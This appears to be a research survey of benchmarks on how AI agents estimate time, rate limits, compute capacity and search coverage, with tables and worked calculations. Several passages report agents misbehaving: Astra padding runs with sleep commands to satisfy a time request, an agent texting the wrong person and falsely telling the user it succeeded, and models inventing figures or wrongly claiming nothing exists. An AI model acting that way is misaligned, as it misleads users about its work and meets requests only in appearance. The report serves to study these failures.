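Agents do much better when they can look back at a record of the run. On 23 finished tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38. Fable's error grew 1.9-fold and Astra's 2.5-fold, both to a factor of about 2.6. The agents had evidently worked out the time from details such as file dates and the reported durations of tool calls.

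The stripped record also left out the model's hidden reasoning, so the agents lost one clue to how much they had written. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from science questions, which leave few other traces. Without those questions, the typical error was 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

When the agents had a tool that reported elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. A harness can therefore give an agent the remaining time as reliably as the remaining token count, but the agent still has to forecast how much time it needs.

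### Working for a requested time

In the largest AgentTime experiment, the researchers told each agent to work on a task "for a full" number of minutes or hours, ranging from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task in three separate sessions, and the requested time usually quadrupled from one session to the next. The agents could check a clock, and the harness did not stop them when the requested time was up.

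| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |

The last column comes from fitting a curve to runs of the same task:

running time ∝ (requested time)^β

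An agent that follows requests exactly has β = 1, and one that ignores them has β = 0. Fable's β was 0.24, and 16^0.24 is about 1.9.

Fable was the best of the three at forecasting its running time but the worst at keeping to a requested one. It mostly worked for as long as the task needed, so it usually ran over the shortest request and stopped well before the longest. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked about 8.5 times longer (β = 0.77) on tasks with no natural end, such as optimising a program, but only about 1.6 times longer on the other benchmarks.

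The experiment asked agents to work for a set time, so it did not test deadlines, which an agent can meet by finishing early. If the requests had been deadlines with 5% leeway, 59% of Fable's runs would have met them, as would 52% of Sol's and 66% of Astra's. These figures are much closer together than the shares of runs that ended on time, though the agents might have behaved differently if given deadlines.

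The researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Fable's β rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and Astra's fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The gap between the models was several times larger than the harness's effect. The swapped runs also went through a different provider, which may have slowed Astra. The requests were for 80 minutes at most.

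An agent can check a clock and still overrun. In one swapped run, the researchers asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. Fable reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the clock, noted that it wanted to pace itself against the 75-second window, and answered after 15 minutes.

### Waiting until the time is up

An agent can also finish on time by idling after its work is done. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. In another 74, it rechecked earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. All 14 runs with a sleep command were among the 49 on-time runs in which Astra had more to do than answer a question, so they made up 29% of that group.

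Sleeping satisfies the wording of the request, but a user who asked for an hour of work probably did not want 50 minutes of waiting. Often the agent had little left to do. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, yet the score was the same for nearly two-thirds of tasks and rose for only about a quarter. When extra time did help, the gain could be large. On one computer task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

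### A limit of 300 seconds

A plan that meets the deadline for a small job can miss it when the job grows slightly. *PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 300 questions about simulated power-grid equipment, with a limit of 300 seconds and 50 tool calls per question. When a model reached either limit, the harness switched off its tools, and the model had to answer from what it had already found. Half of the questions required comparing three, four or five devices. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results on those questions.

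| Devices | Average tool calls | Average time | Reached the time limit | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.7 | 188 s | 4% | 60% |
| 4 | 30.4 | 228 s | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 35.6 | 286 s | 48% | 40% |

When the number of devices rose from three to five, the average time rose by about half, but the share of questions that ran out of time rose twelvefold because the average had moved close to the limit. Time was the binding limit because an agent can make 50 calls in 300 seconds only if they average six seconds or less, including the model's own writing, and Sol averaged about eight seconds per call with five devices.

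The deadline probably does not explain the whole drop in accuracy. From three devices to four, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, while the share of questions that reached the limit rose by only six. The groups also contained different questions.

How much work fits into 300 seconds depends on the model and on the service that runs it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the limit on 96% of the questions with only three devices. The share of questions that reach the limit can also change between batches of runs with the same model. On the same 60 questions, Sol reached the limit 22% of the time in the main batch and 37% to 42% in three others, although it had fewer devices to search through in those. The service may have supplied a different version of the model.

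*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated workplace, avoids this problem by counting each turn as 30 simulated seconds for every model. An eight-hour day therefore allows at most 960 turns, however fast the model is. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes the time limit close to a limit on turns, which an agent can count. A test with a fixed time per turn can't show whether an agent would notice that a real service had slowed down.

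### Choosing between a fast provider and a good one

When several services do the same job, switching to a faster one may let a plan meet its deadline. A language model could choose the service, but that takes time too. *Outcome-Aware Tool Selection for Semantic Routers* (2026) estimates that a 500-millisecond model call to select a tool would add 25% to the time of a two-second request and 250% to that of a 200-millisecond request. Developers can instead use a router, a separate program that picks a service for each call within a few milliseconds.

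Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, designed a router for this purpose. The agent decides what kind of tool to use, such as a web search, and the router picks the provider, mainly by the score

û / (1 + τ̂/L_ref)

Here û is the expected quality of the provider's answer, from 0 to 1, and τ̂ is its expected latency. L_ref is a reference latency that the operator sets, 1,500 milliseconds in most of the tests. The router updates τ̂ after each call and estimates û from a small language model's grades of the answers. It also gives a bonus to providers it has little data on, so that it keeps trying them.

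Suppose a slow provider takes 1,200 milliseconds and answers 64% of questions correctly, while a fast one takes 150 milliseconds and answers 12% correctly. The accuracies are close to those of two providers in the researchers' tests. The scores are

slow provider: 0.64 / (1 + 1,200/1,500) = 0.36

fast provider: 0.12 / (1 + 150/1,500) = 0.11

so the router chooses the slow provider. A common alternative is to subtract a penalty for latency from the quality. With a weight of 0.4 on quality and 0.6 on latency, the slow provider scores 0.4 × 0.64 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.22 and the fast one 0.4 × 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.1 = −0.01. The fast provider wins even though it is usually wrong. Under the division rule, a provider with a quality of zero scores zero, however fast it is.

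In a test with simulated delays, the new router answered 17.5 percentage points more questions correctly than a simpler one that kept choosing the fast, low-quality provider. Most of that advantage disappears when the subtraction rule uses a better weight. In the example, any weight on quality above about 0.57 makes the subtraction rule choose the slow provider too. The best weight Chu and colleagues tried gave 58.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for their router. The main benefit of division may be that the operator does not have to find that weight.

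Neither rule checks whether there is enough time. With the same L_ref, a provider that takes 15 seconds and has a quality of 0.9 scores 0.082, while one that takes 1.5 seconds and has a quality of 0.15 scores 0.075. The router would choose the first even if the user needed an answer within five seconds. To meet a deadline, the router would have to exclude providers that are too slow before comparing the rest.

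### Avoiding servers that are down

A provider's latency can also change suddenly. *NetMCP* (Li, Du and Huang, 2025) simulates network conditions for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Five of its 15 test servers offered the same web search under differently worded descriptions, and one of those five had outages.

A router that matched requests to server descriptions picked a search server in 92% to 98% of tasks, but 91% to 96% of its calls failed because it kept choosing a server that had outages. A second router, SONAR, also used each server's recent latencies. It had no failures, and its average latency was about 22 milliseconds, compared with about 900 milliseconds for the first router.

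The size of the difference depends on the set-up. If the best-matching description had belonged to a healthy server, the first router would have done much better. Switching servers also didn't make SONAR's search results worse, because all five servers ran the same search. SONAR adds weighted scores for relevance and network quality, so if providers differed in quality, it could choose a fast but poor one, as Chu and colleagues warn.

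NetMCP also tested having a language model rank the candidate tools by how well they matched the request. The ranking took more than 20 seconds per request on average, before the tool started.

Routers made the latency-based choices in both studies, so the results do not show whether a language model can weigh latency itself. These routers also choose a service for only one call at a time. If an agent had to add 40,000 job titles, a router could switch it from a service that answers in two seconds to one that takes a second, but the agent would still have to work out whether the whole task could finish in eight hours.

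## Judging rate limits and capacity

Whether a service can handle 40,000 requests in eight hours depends on how many it accepts per minute and how quickly it answers each one. An agent can often calculate the effect of a rate limit before it starts. Most tests, however, measure only what agents do after a service refuses a request.

### How services count requests

Under a sliding window, the service adds up the requests from the past 60 seconds and refuses a new one if the total would exceed the limit. Under a token bucket, which Anthropic uses, each request draws on an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. The "tokens" here are units of allowance, not pieces of words.

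Suppose the limit is 500 requests a minute and the agent has been idle. Under a sliding window, it can send 500 requests at once but then has to wait a minute. Under a token bucket that holds 500, it can send 500 at once and then one more every 0.12 seconds, for almost 1,000 in the first minute. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026) prove in *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* that any schedule that respects the sliding window also satisfies a token bucket of the same size that starts full. A schedule that satisfies the token bucket can still break the sliding window limit, so an agent that does not know which method a service uses should plan for the sliding window and accept some loss of speed.

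If the bucket holds b requests and refills at rate r, an agent can send at most b + rt requests by time t. Sending N requests therefore takes at least

t = (N − b)/r

when N is larger than b. The size of b matters most for short jobs. At 500 requests a minute, 600 requests take 12 seconds if b is 500 and 71 seconds if b is 8. For 40,000 requests, the times are 79 and 80 minutes.

To reach the permitted rate, the agent also needs enough requests in progress at the same time:

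concurrency = rate × latency

If each request takes 12 seconds, an agent needs 100 requests in progress at once to send 500 a minute. If it waits for each answer before sending the next request, it sends only five a minute.

A service that refuses a request for exceeding a limit usually returns error code 429, "Too Many Requests", which *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) added to the web's standard codes. The response often includes a "retry-after" field with the number of seconds to wait. Anthropic leaves this field out when a customer has reached the monthly spending cap, so a harness that reads the whole response can tell a short wait from a long one.

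OpenAI also sends a 429 error when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, even if it is within the per-minute limits. The company advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from one million to five million takes four such increases, or about an hour. A plan that assumes full speed from the first minute would underestimate how long the work will take, even if it used the correct limits.

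### A hidden binding limit

Services often apply several limits at once. Suppose an agent has to classify 5,000 documents of 6,000 tokens each, using a service that allows 500 requests and 400,000 tokens a minute.

| Limit | Total needed | Allowed per minute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 5,000 | 500 | 10 min |
| Tokens | 30 million | 400,000 | 75 min |

The token limit is the binding one, allowing only about 67 documents a minute. An agent that checked only the request limit would expect to finish in 10 minutes, but by then it would have processed about 667 documents, or 13% of the total. Starting with a full token bucket would save one minute.

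Processing takes equally long under either limit when each document has 800 tokens (400,000 ÷ 500). The request limit sets the pace for shorter documents, and the token limit does for longer ones. The agent therefore needs to know how long the documents are, which it cannot learn from the service's documentation.

The right remedy also depends on which limit is reached first. OpenAI suggests putting several tasks into each request when a customer has run out of requests but still has tokens. That would not help here, because the total number of tokens would stay the same. Caching would help if much of each request were repeated text and the service did not count cached tokens toward the limit. If 4,000 of the 6,000 tokens were cached instructions, the job would take 25 minutes.

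Providers also count tokens differently. OpenAI counts the larger of the request's estimated length and the maximum reply length the developer has set. Setting that maximum to 12,000 tokens would double the job's time to 150 minutes, even if every reply were one word. Anthropic ignores the maximum and counts output tokens as the model produces them, under a separate limit. Its lowest standard limits for Claude Fable 5.x are 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. If the agent had to write a 2,000-token summary of each document, the input would take 60 minutes and the output 100. Which limit slows the job more depends on the length of the replies, which the agent can only estimate in advance.

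### How agents react to a refusal

*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tested agents in a simulated personal assistant with 86 functions. Some functions rejected a request because of a restriction, such as a quota or a size cap, and the error message contained a hint about a workaround. Others failed completely, and the agent was supposed to report the fault to the user. A language model graded each response from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer. The seven agents averaged 2.77 on restricted functions and 3.72 on failed ones. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the best score on restricted functions, 3.27.

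In one case, a user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The agent, which was either Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-OSS-120B, the two models examined most closely, requested the last ten messages, and the service replied that it could retrieve only recent history. The reference answer was to request fewer messages, such as three. Instead, the agent texted the first person in the contact list and told the user it had sent the message successfully.

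That case involved an amount, but others did not. For example, when the service had no weather data for Paris, the reference answer was to look up a nearby place. So the average measures how well agents find workarounds in general. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) tested 429 errors separately, using agents built on older models. The agents completed 75 of 80 runs with simulated 429 errors and 79 of 80 with simulated timeouts. Gupta reports that the 429 errors led agents to abandon tasks instead of retrying, but a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance.

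In *ToolMisuseBench*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) report no successes on tasks with rate limits, compared with success on about half of those with timeouts. But they tested three scripted programs, so their result shows only that simple repair rules failed. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) covers seven kinds of fault, but not rate limits.

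### Foreseeing a refusal

An agent can handle every 429 error correctly and still accept a job that it can't finish in time. If the 5,000 documents were due in 30 minutes, an agent that waited for the time specified in each error before retrying would process about 2,000 of them. To predict this, it would have to multiply the number of documents by their average length and compare the result with the number of tokens the limit allows in 30 minutes.

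Gupta's test could not measure whether agents can judge rate limits, because the simulator produced 429 errors at random, however fast the agent worked. *Beyond Perfect APIs* reveals each restriction only after the agent has made the request, so it does not measure whether the agent can anticipate restrictions either.

No published study appears to test whether language-model agents, given a workload, rate limits and a deadline, accept only the jobs that can finish in time. The threshold test described earlier could use the document example, with deadlines of 70 and 80 minutes. Current models can do the arithmetic when asked. The test would show whether they notice that the token limit matters when the user mentions only the documents and the deadline.

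### Throttling agents from outside

Developers can also have other software keep agents within rate limits. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between a group of agents and the provider. It also reports an incident in which three of 11 coding agents sharing one account crashed after using about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes. However, the errors were dropped connections and a gateway fault, not 429 errors, so the rate limit may not have been the cause.

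HiveMind reads the remaining allowance from the provider's responses and pauses agents when the allowance is nearly used up. For providers that do not report the allowance, it keeps its own count. When responses are fast, it gradually allows more requests at once, and when they slow down or fail, it halves the number. If a request fails for a temporary reason, HiveMind sends it again after a delay, so the agent gets only a slow response. Managing retries centrally keeps ten agents from all retrying at the same moment and exceeding the limit again.

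In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, between 73% and 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind, and between 0% and 18% failed with it. The researchers then turned off one part at a time in a simulation of the 11-agent incident:

| Version | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 |
| Without rate-limit tracking | 0 |
| Without a cap on simultaneous requests | 0 |
| Without adjustment to speed and errors | 1 |
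| Without retries | 7 |
| Only the cap on simultaneous requests | 9 |

Reacting to errors mattered much more here than avoiding them. However, the simulation also made 13% of requests fail at random, which foresight could not have prevented. Differences of one or two agents mean little, since the complete system lost two of the 11 agents in the main test of the same scenario.

The simulated agents were also more fragile than many real ones. Each was a script that stopped at the first error it could not recover from, whereas OpenAI's official libraries automatically retry many 429 errors. The researchers also tested HiveMind with real models on local servers, but those servers queued excess requests, so no agents failed with or without HiveMind.

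HiveMind controls the pace of requests but does not calculate whether a job can meet its deadline. For the 5,000 documents, it would keep the agents within 400,000 tokens a minute, but the job would still take 75 minutes.

### Planning requests in advance

Mortezaagha and Rahgozar's scheduler comes closer to planning ahead. Given a set of linked tasks and an estimate of the tokens each will use, it decides which of five models should do each task and when. A general-purpose solver looks for a plan that keeps requests and tokens within their limits in every 60-second window, while weighing finishing time, cost and the risk that a model fails. The scheduler replans when a task fails, creates new tasks or takes much more or less time than expected.

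The researchers tested the scheduler against a standard rule that gives each task to whichever available model can finish it soonest. In simulations of 20 sets of tasks, the scheduler finished in 123 seconds on average, compared with 222 for the rule, and cost 11% less. The simulator counted tokens the same way as the scheduler, which favoured the scheduler. The prices and the models' failure rates were illustrative.

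A larger follow-up with 80 new sets confirmed the speed advantage but changed the conclusion about the risk of failure. In the first test, ignoring that risk made the scheduler faster and cheaper, with no measurable loss of completed tasks. In the follow-up, ignoring it lowered the share of completed tasks by 1.0 percentage point and no longer saved a measurable amount of time. The complete scheduler, which considered the risk, completed about as many tasks as the simpler rule.

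In the follow-up, planning once at the start was 21 seconds faster on average than planning repeatedly. When spending ran over the estimates, repeated planning prioritized saving money and moved work to a free model. That model was slow and could handle only one request at a time, so its capacity became the new limit. Letting the scheduler overspend somewhat to gain speed closed about 72% of the time gap.

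The scheduler still received 1.3 refusals per run in the first test, because tasks used more tokens than it had planned for. In a single live run, real models wrote 1.3 to 2.2 times as much as estimated.

### How many tools fit in a context window

The context window is a capacity, and tool descriptions can fill much of it before an agent starts work, because the harness usually gives the model one for every tool. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tools from Alibaba's cloud services fit in each model's window.

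| Model | Context window (tokens) | Tools that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,000,000 | 774 |
| Qwen-Plus | 1,000,000 | 627 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 270 |
| Qwen3-Max | 256,000 | 198 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 125 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | 98 |

Alibaba's Security Center alone has 921 tools, more than any of these models could hold. The figure for GPT-5.2 may be too low, because the model used 27,100 tokens with 60 tools in another test. At that rate, 400,000 tokens would hold about 885 tools, still fewer than 921.

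Newer models with larger windows might not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 93,000 tokens with the same 60 tools, or about 1,550 per tool. If the Security Center's descriptions are about as long, all 921 would take about 1.4 million tokens, more than the one million that most of Anthropic's current models can hold.

Performance also suffers before the window is full. Qwen3-Max took more than 100 seconds to choose a tool and prepare the call with 120 tools, and more than 200 seconds with 180. As the researchers added tools, the share of requests in which a model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. An agent that compares its needs only with the advertised capacity will therefore overestimate how much it can handle.

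Li and colleagues reduce the demand with a system that searches the full list of tools and shows the agent a short selection. The right tool was among the top 15 in 98% of cases. If a task needed ten different tools and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be 18%, though the agent could search again.

The study measured what fits but did not test whether a model can judge this. Before a run, a harness can count the tokens in the tool descriptions exactly, but it must estimate how much room to leave for the history and for results that the tools have not yet returned.

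### Memory and machine size

Before starting a computing job, an agent may have to choose a machine with enough memory. For running a language model on a graphics processor (GPU), *EffGen* (2026), a software framework for agents, estimates the memory needed as

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter × overhead factor

With an overhead factor of 1.2 as a margin, a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 16.8 gigabytes. The parameters alone take 14 gigabytes, but the model would not fit on a 16-gigabyte GPU. Storing each parameter in one byte would reduce the total to 8.4 gigabytes. EffGen separately estimates the memory for the data being processed, and ordinary code checks whether enough is free.

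Other developers also take much of this judgement away from the agent. *AlphaLab* (2026), in which agents run machine-learning experiments, includes the GPU's 80-gigabyte limit in the prompt and suggests starting with batches of 64 examples. The program *xMem* (2025) uses a trace of a training job on a CPU to estimate how much GPU memory the job will need. Measuring this on the GPU could cause the memory failure that the estimate is meant to prevent.

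*TenonAgent* (2026) shows what happens when such estimates are too high or too low. It manages many agents that share 8 gigabytes of memory and predicts how much each action will need. With its full predictor, up to 34 agents ran at once without a memory failure. A fixed predictor overestimated the need, so at most 20 agents ran at once and much of the memory went unused. A predictor based only on past use missed sudden increases, which caused two memory failures and made the work take 33.7% longer. The program made these predictions, not the agents, so the results don't show whether the agents could have made them.

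In *Agentic Orchestration of HPC Applications in Cloud* (2026), agents selected cloud machines for scientific programs. For two of the programs, they chose the same machine type more than half the time, often describing it as optimised for this kind of work. The researchers suspect the models learned this from advertising in their training data. Even so, letting the model decide gave the best performance of the strategies they tried.

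The same study also tested a sizing function supplied by the user. Its estimates were too large, and the jobs ran out of memory or time. The agent could reduce the problem size after each failure, but it did not get a working result within ten attempts. If a job must shrink to a sixteenth of its original size, halving it each time takes four reductions, while cutting it by 10% each time takes 27.

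*Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) gave models a single scheduling problem with all the amounts stated. Some, including GPT-4.1, underestimated how long data transfers would take or overlooked conflicts over resources. *BatchBench* (2026) proposes a broader test of how agents and other programs adjust the number of machines for a job, but has no results yet.

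An agent can also score well on performance while judging capacity poorly. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that researchers score training set-ups by speed or by how fully they use the hardware. An agent that finds a fast set-up after five runs fail for lack of memory could get the same score as one that correctly predicted which set-ups would fit in memory. A better test would record the agent's memory estimate before the first run and whether that run succeeded.

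A memory failure can stop the agent as well as the job. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes a run in which a job used too much memory and the operating system shut down the agent's own program. Raising the memory limit was not enough, so the researchers also blocked commands that started large batches of work, to make the agent do the work one piece at a time.

### Whether a load will fit

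Physical capacity can involve several limits. Twenty boxes of 0.1 cubic metres each need 2 cubic metres, so a van with 3 cubic metres has enough volume. If each box weighs 60 kilograms, the load is 1,200 kilograms, and a van rated for 800 kilograms cannot carry it safely. A pole could be too long for the van even if it met the volume and weight limits. An agent that checks only the volume makes the same mistake as one that checks only the request limit.

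None of the studies above tests whether an agent can estimate if a load will fit. The Warehouse simulation comes closest, because its storage is limited. But the models could read in the log how much space they had used earlier, whereas someone loading a van has to estimate the load's size and weight before moving it.

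## Judging whether a source or a search covers enough

A provider can publish a rate limit or the size of a disk, but it usually can't publish coverage, because that depends on which items a task needs. Suppose a user wants the yearly rainfall in 12 regions from 1995 to 2024, a total of 360 figures. A rainfall database is the right kind of source, but one that starts in 2005 and leaves out three of the regions has only 180 of them.

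The same source can also be much more complete for one task than for another. The review *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* lists estimates that France's hospital database contains 73% of severe influenza cases but only 37% of cases of a haemorrhagic fever caused by hantaviruses.

An agent has to judge how much a source covers before choosing it, and how much its own search has found when deciding whether to stop. The two shortfalls combine, so if a source has 92% of the relevant items and a search finds 80% of those, the agent ends up with about 74% of the relevant items.

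### Partial and empty results

A tool can give a valid answer from only part of a source. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examined 15 scientific tools and traced most failures to interfaces that exposed only some of the underlying data, for example by lacking certain fields or filters. An agent that treats such an answer as complete can draw a false conclusion from the missing data.

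Agents sometimes fail to notice that search results may be incomplete, even when the tool's description mentions the limit. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), search tools returned at most five results, as their documentation stated. When a search returned five calendar events, the model assumed there were no others.

Newer models may be better at judging whether a search covers enough. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on instructions that fitted two records equally well. Most of the earlier agents stopped when the search listed both records, but when it listed one and included the other only in the total count, they acted on the one they could see. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra usually opened the second record.

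An empty result can be just as misleading. In *SilentProbe* (2026), a test of commercial services as agent tools, 94 of 192 runs ended with a response containing no records. The models tried another search term in 11 of those runs and never recovered any records. Some, looking for people who work in information security, tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the term the service accepted was "it". In 41% of these failures the models falsely reported that nothing existed, and in 12% they invented a figure.

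### Choosing a service when nothing matches

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when a search finds no match. The agent talks to a simulated user, searches a database of 3,971 social services in Indiana and recommends one or two. In half of the 240 conversations, the user's stated conditions match a service. In the other half they match nothing, and the user would accept an alternative but mentions it only if the agent asks. The table shows how often four of the seven models recommended exactly the right services.

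| Model | Stated conditions match | Alternative needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.8% | 30.0% |

All seven models did worse when the user had to compromise. Li and colleagues suggest that some agents treated the empty result as final, while others relaxed too many conditions or lost track of earlier ones. The eight-turn limit may also have contributed, since GPT-OSS-120B averaged 7.3 turns in these conversations.

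HoosierHelp shows how agents react to a gap, but not whether they can estimate its size. Each condition is a yes/no filter, and an agent can see the gap from an empty result. Every conversation has a right answer in the database, so the agent never has to conclude that no suitable service exists.

### Enough evidence for one answer

When a question has a single answer, an agent can often tell from the material it has found whether it needs more. *Sufficient Context* (2024) labelled retrieved documents by whether they were enough to infer the answer. The search tool may not indicate when the answer is missing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) deleted answers from an index, and the tool still returned the usual number of passages.

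*ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information agents gather when researchers know how much the agents need. The agent solves logic puzzles about who lives in which house, with which pet, favourite food and so on. The researchers withheld one to six clues and let the agent ask yes/no questions to make up for them. They treated the number of withheld clues as the minimum number of questions needed.

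GPT-5 asked 70% to 270% more questions than this minimum. With four missing clues, that would be about 7 to 15 questions. Other models often asked too few. GPT-OSS-120B fell short of the minimum in 29% to 50% of puzzles, depending on puzzle size and the number of missing clues, compared with 1% to 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 6% for GPT-5. On small puzzles with two missing clues, GPT-OSS-120B was 78 percentage points more accurate when it asked enough questions than when it did not.

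Some of GPT-5's extra questions are unavoidable, because a yes/no answer can at best halve the number of equally likely solutions. If two missing clues leave 40 equally likely solutions, even a perfect reasoner needs more than five questions on average (log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3), but the benchmark's minimum is two. An agent could reach that minimum only by guessing the missing clues. This may also explain why accuracy dropped substantially when Zhao and colleagues gave agents a budget equal to the minimum. Cases where a model asked too few questions are easier to interpret, because the model usually had to guess the solution.

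Agents can also keep searching when they have enough. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave the model Nemotron the decisive passages at the start of 51 runs. In 19 of them, the model searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then gave no answer.

Agents can make stopping errors even when they judge each result. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely stopped in response to their own judgements that a source was useless. When small models were told how many actions they had, they tended to answer at the deadline, whether 8 actions or 16. Under an enforced stopping rule, they answered at the same point with either budget.

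### Estimating how much a search has missed

Coverage is harder to judge when the task is to find every matching item, because the agent can count the items it has found but can't tell how many exist.

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate the total from the overlap between two searches. Suppose one search finds 60 items and another finds 50, with 30 in common. The second search found half of the items that the first one found. If every item is equally easy to find, the second search probably found about half of everything, so about 100 items exist. For searches that find n₁ and n₂ items with m in common,

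m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N, so N ≈ n₁n₂/m = 60 × 50/30 = 100

Together the searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different items, so their estimated coverage is 80%.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to an 1896 study of fish migration and derives formulas for its uncertainty. In this example, the formulas give an average of 22 missed items, with a standard deviation of 9. One standard deviation either way puts coverage between about 72% and 86%, which would not show whether the search had reached 80%.

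The larger problem is that similar searches tend to find the same items. Suppose 100 items exist and an agent runs two searches with nearly the same wording. They find 60 and 50 items, with 45 in common. The formula estimates a total of 60 × 50/45 ≈ 67 items. The searches found 65 different items, so coverage appears to be 98% when it is 65%.

Even searches with different wording may both miss hard-to-find items, and Webster and Kemp warn that both searchers will then overrate their coverage. Similarly, *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that a laboratory diagnosis may make a case more likely to be reported, which increases the overlap between laboratory lists and official reports and makes reporting look more complete. Conversely, if an agent reads its first results and deliberately looks elsewhere, the overlap shrinks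 and coverage may look worse than it is.

Two searches of the same database also can't reveal what the database lacks. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) points out that the method works only if the samples come from the whole population of interest. To judge a source, an agent therefore has to compare it with an independently compiled source.

### Benchmarks that require every item

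Several benchmarks now score agents on whether their lists are complete. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 200 tasks that required filling in a table with information from the web. The best system completed 5.1% of them without any missing, wrong or extra entries. People working alone did so for 20%.

These low rates don't show that the agents stopped too early. One task requires a table of 533 concerts. An agent that got each concert right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole table right in 0.5% of attempts. With enough retries, agents scored close to 80% on individual entries, so Wong and colleagues conclude that completeness was the main obstacle.

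*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separates answer lists that are too short from those that are too long. Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent answered 66.1% of the 900 questions exactly right. On 13.7% it found only some of the right items, on 10.3% it found them all but added wrong ones, and on the remaining 10% it found none. Because the researchers scored only the final answers, they can't tell whether an agent recognised that its list was complete or happened to stop at the right moment.

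### Searching large collections

In *MExAS*, Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) tested newer agents on ten collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents. They knew which documents matched each request, so they could measure coverage exactly. One task was to find every medical paper that reported a particular drug reaction. In most collections, about 5% of the documents matched.

The table shows results on random halves of the collections. Recall is the share of matching documents that the agent returned, and precision is the share of returned documents that matched. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, ran in a program that made it read every document.

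| Agent | Recall | Precision | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 80.8% | 43.5% | 1.61 | $29 |

Sol and Astra read small samples of the documents, wrote rules to pick out matches and applied the rules to the rest. Opus usually divided the documents among helper agents, with a median of 56.5 per run. Luna read every document but still missed almost a fifth of the matches.

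The agents had an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of about 93% on samples of 100 documents, where they did not have to search. The best score in the full task was 64.4%. Part of this drop comes from matches being rarer in the full task than in the samples, where half the documents matched. An agent that finds 93% of the matches and wrongly accepts 7% of the non-matches has a precision of 93% when half the documents match, but only 41% when 5% do.

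The drop in recall is better evidence of a search problem, because rarity alone does not lower recall. As the collections grew from a tenth of their full size to their full size, recall fell from 80% to 48% for one of the two OpenAI models and from 84% to 53% for the other, but only from 84% to 81% for Opus.

### Judging coverage or stopping at a plausible result

In one MExAS task, Sol had to find statements that contradicted their accompanying passages. It saw most of the text of 4,510 documents when given a quarter of the collection, but of only 1,338 when given all 290,956 documents. An agent that judged its coverage should read more as a collection grows, or at least report that it has left more unread. On the full collection, Sol returned 3,260 documents, of which 2,057 were correct, and missed more than 80% of the matches.

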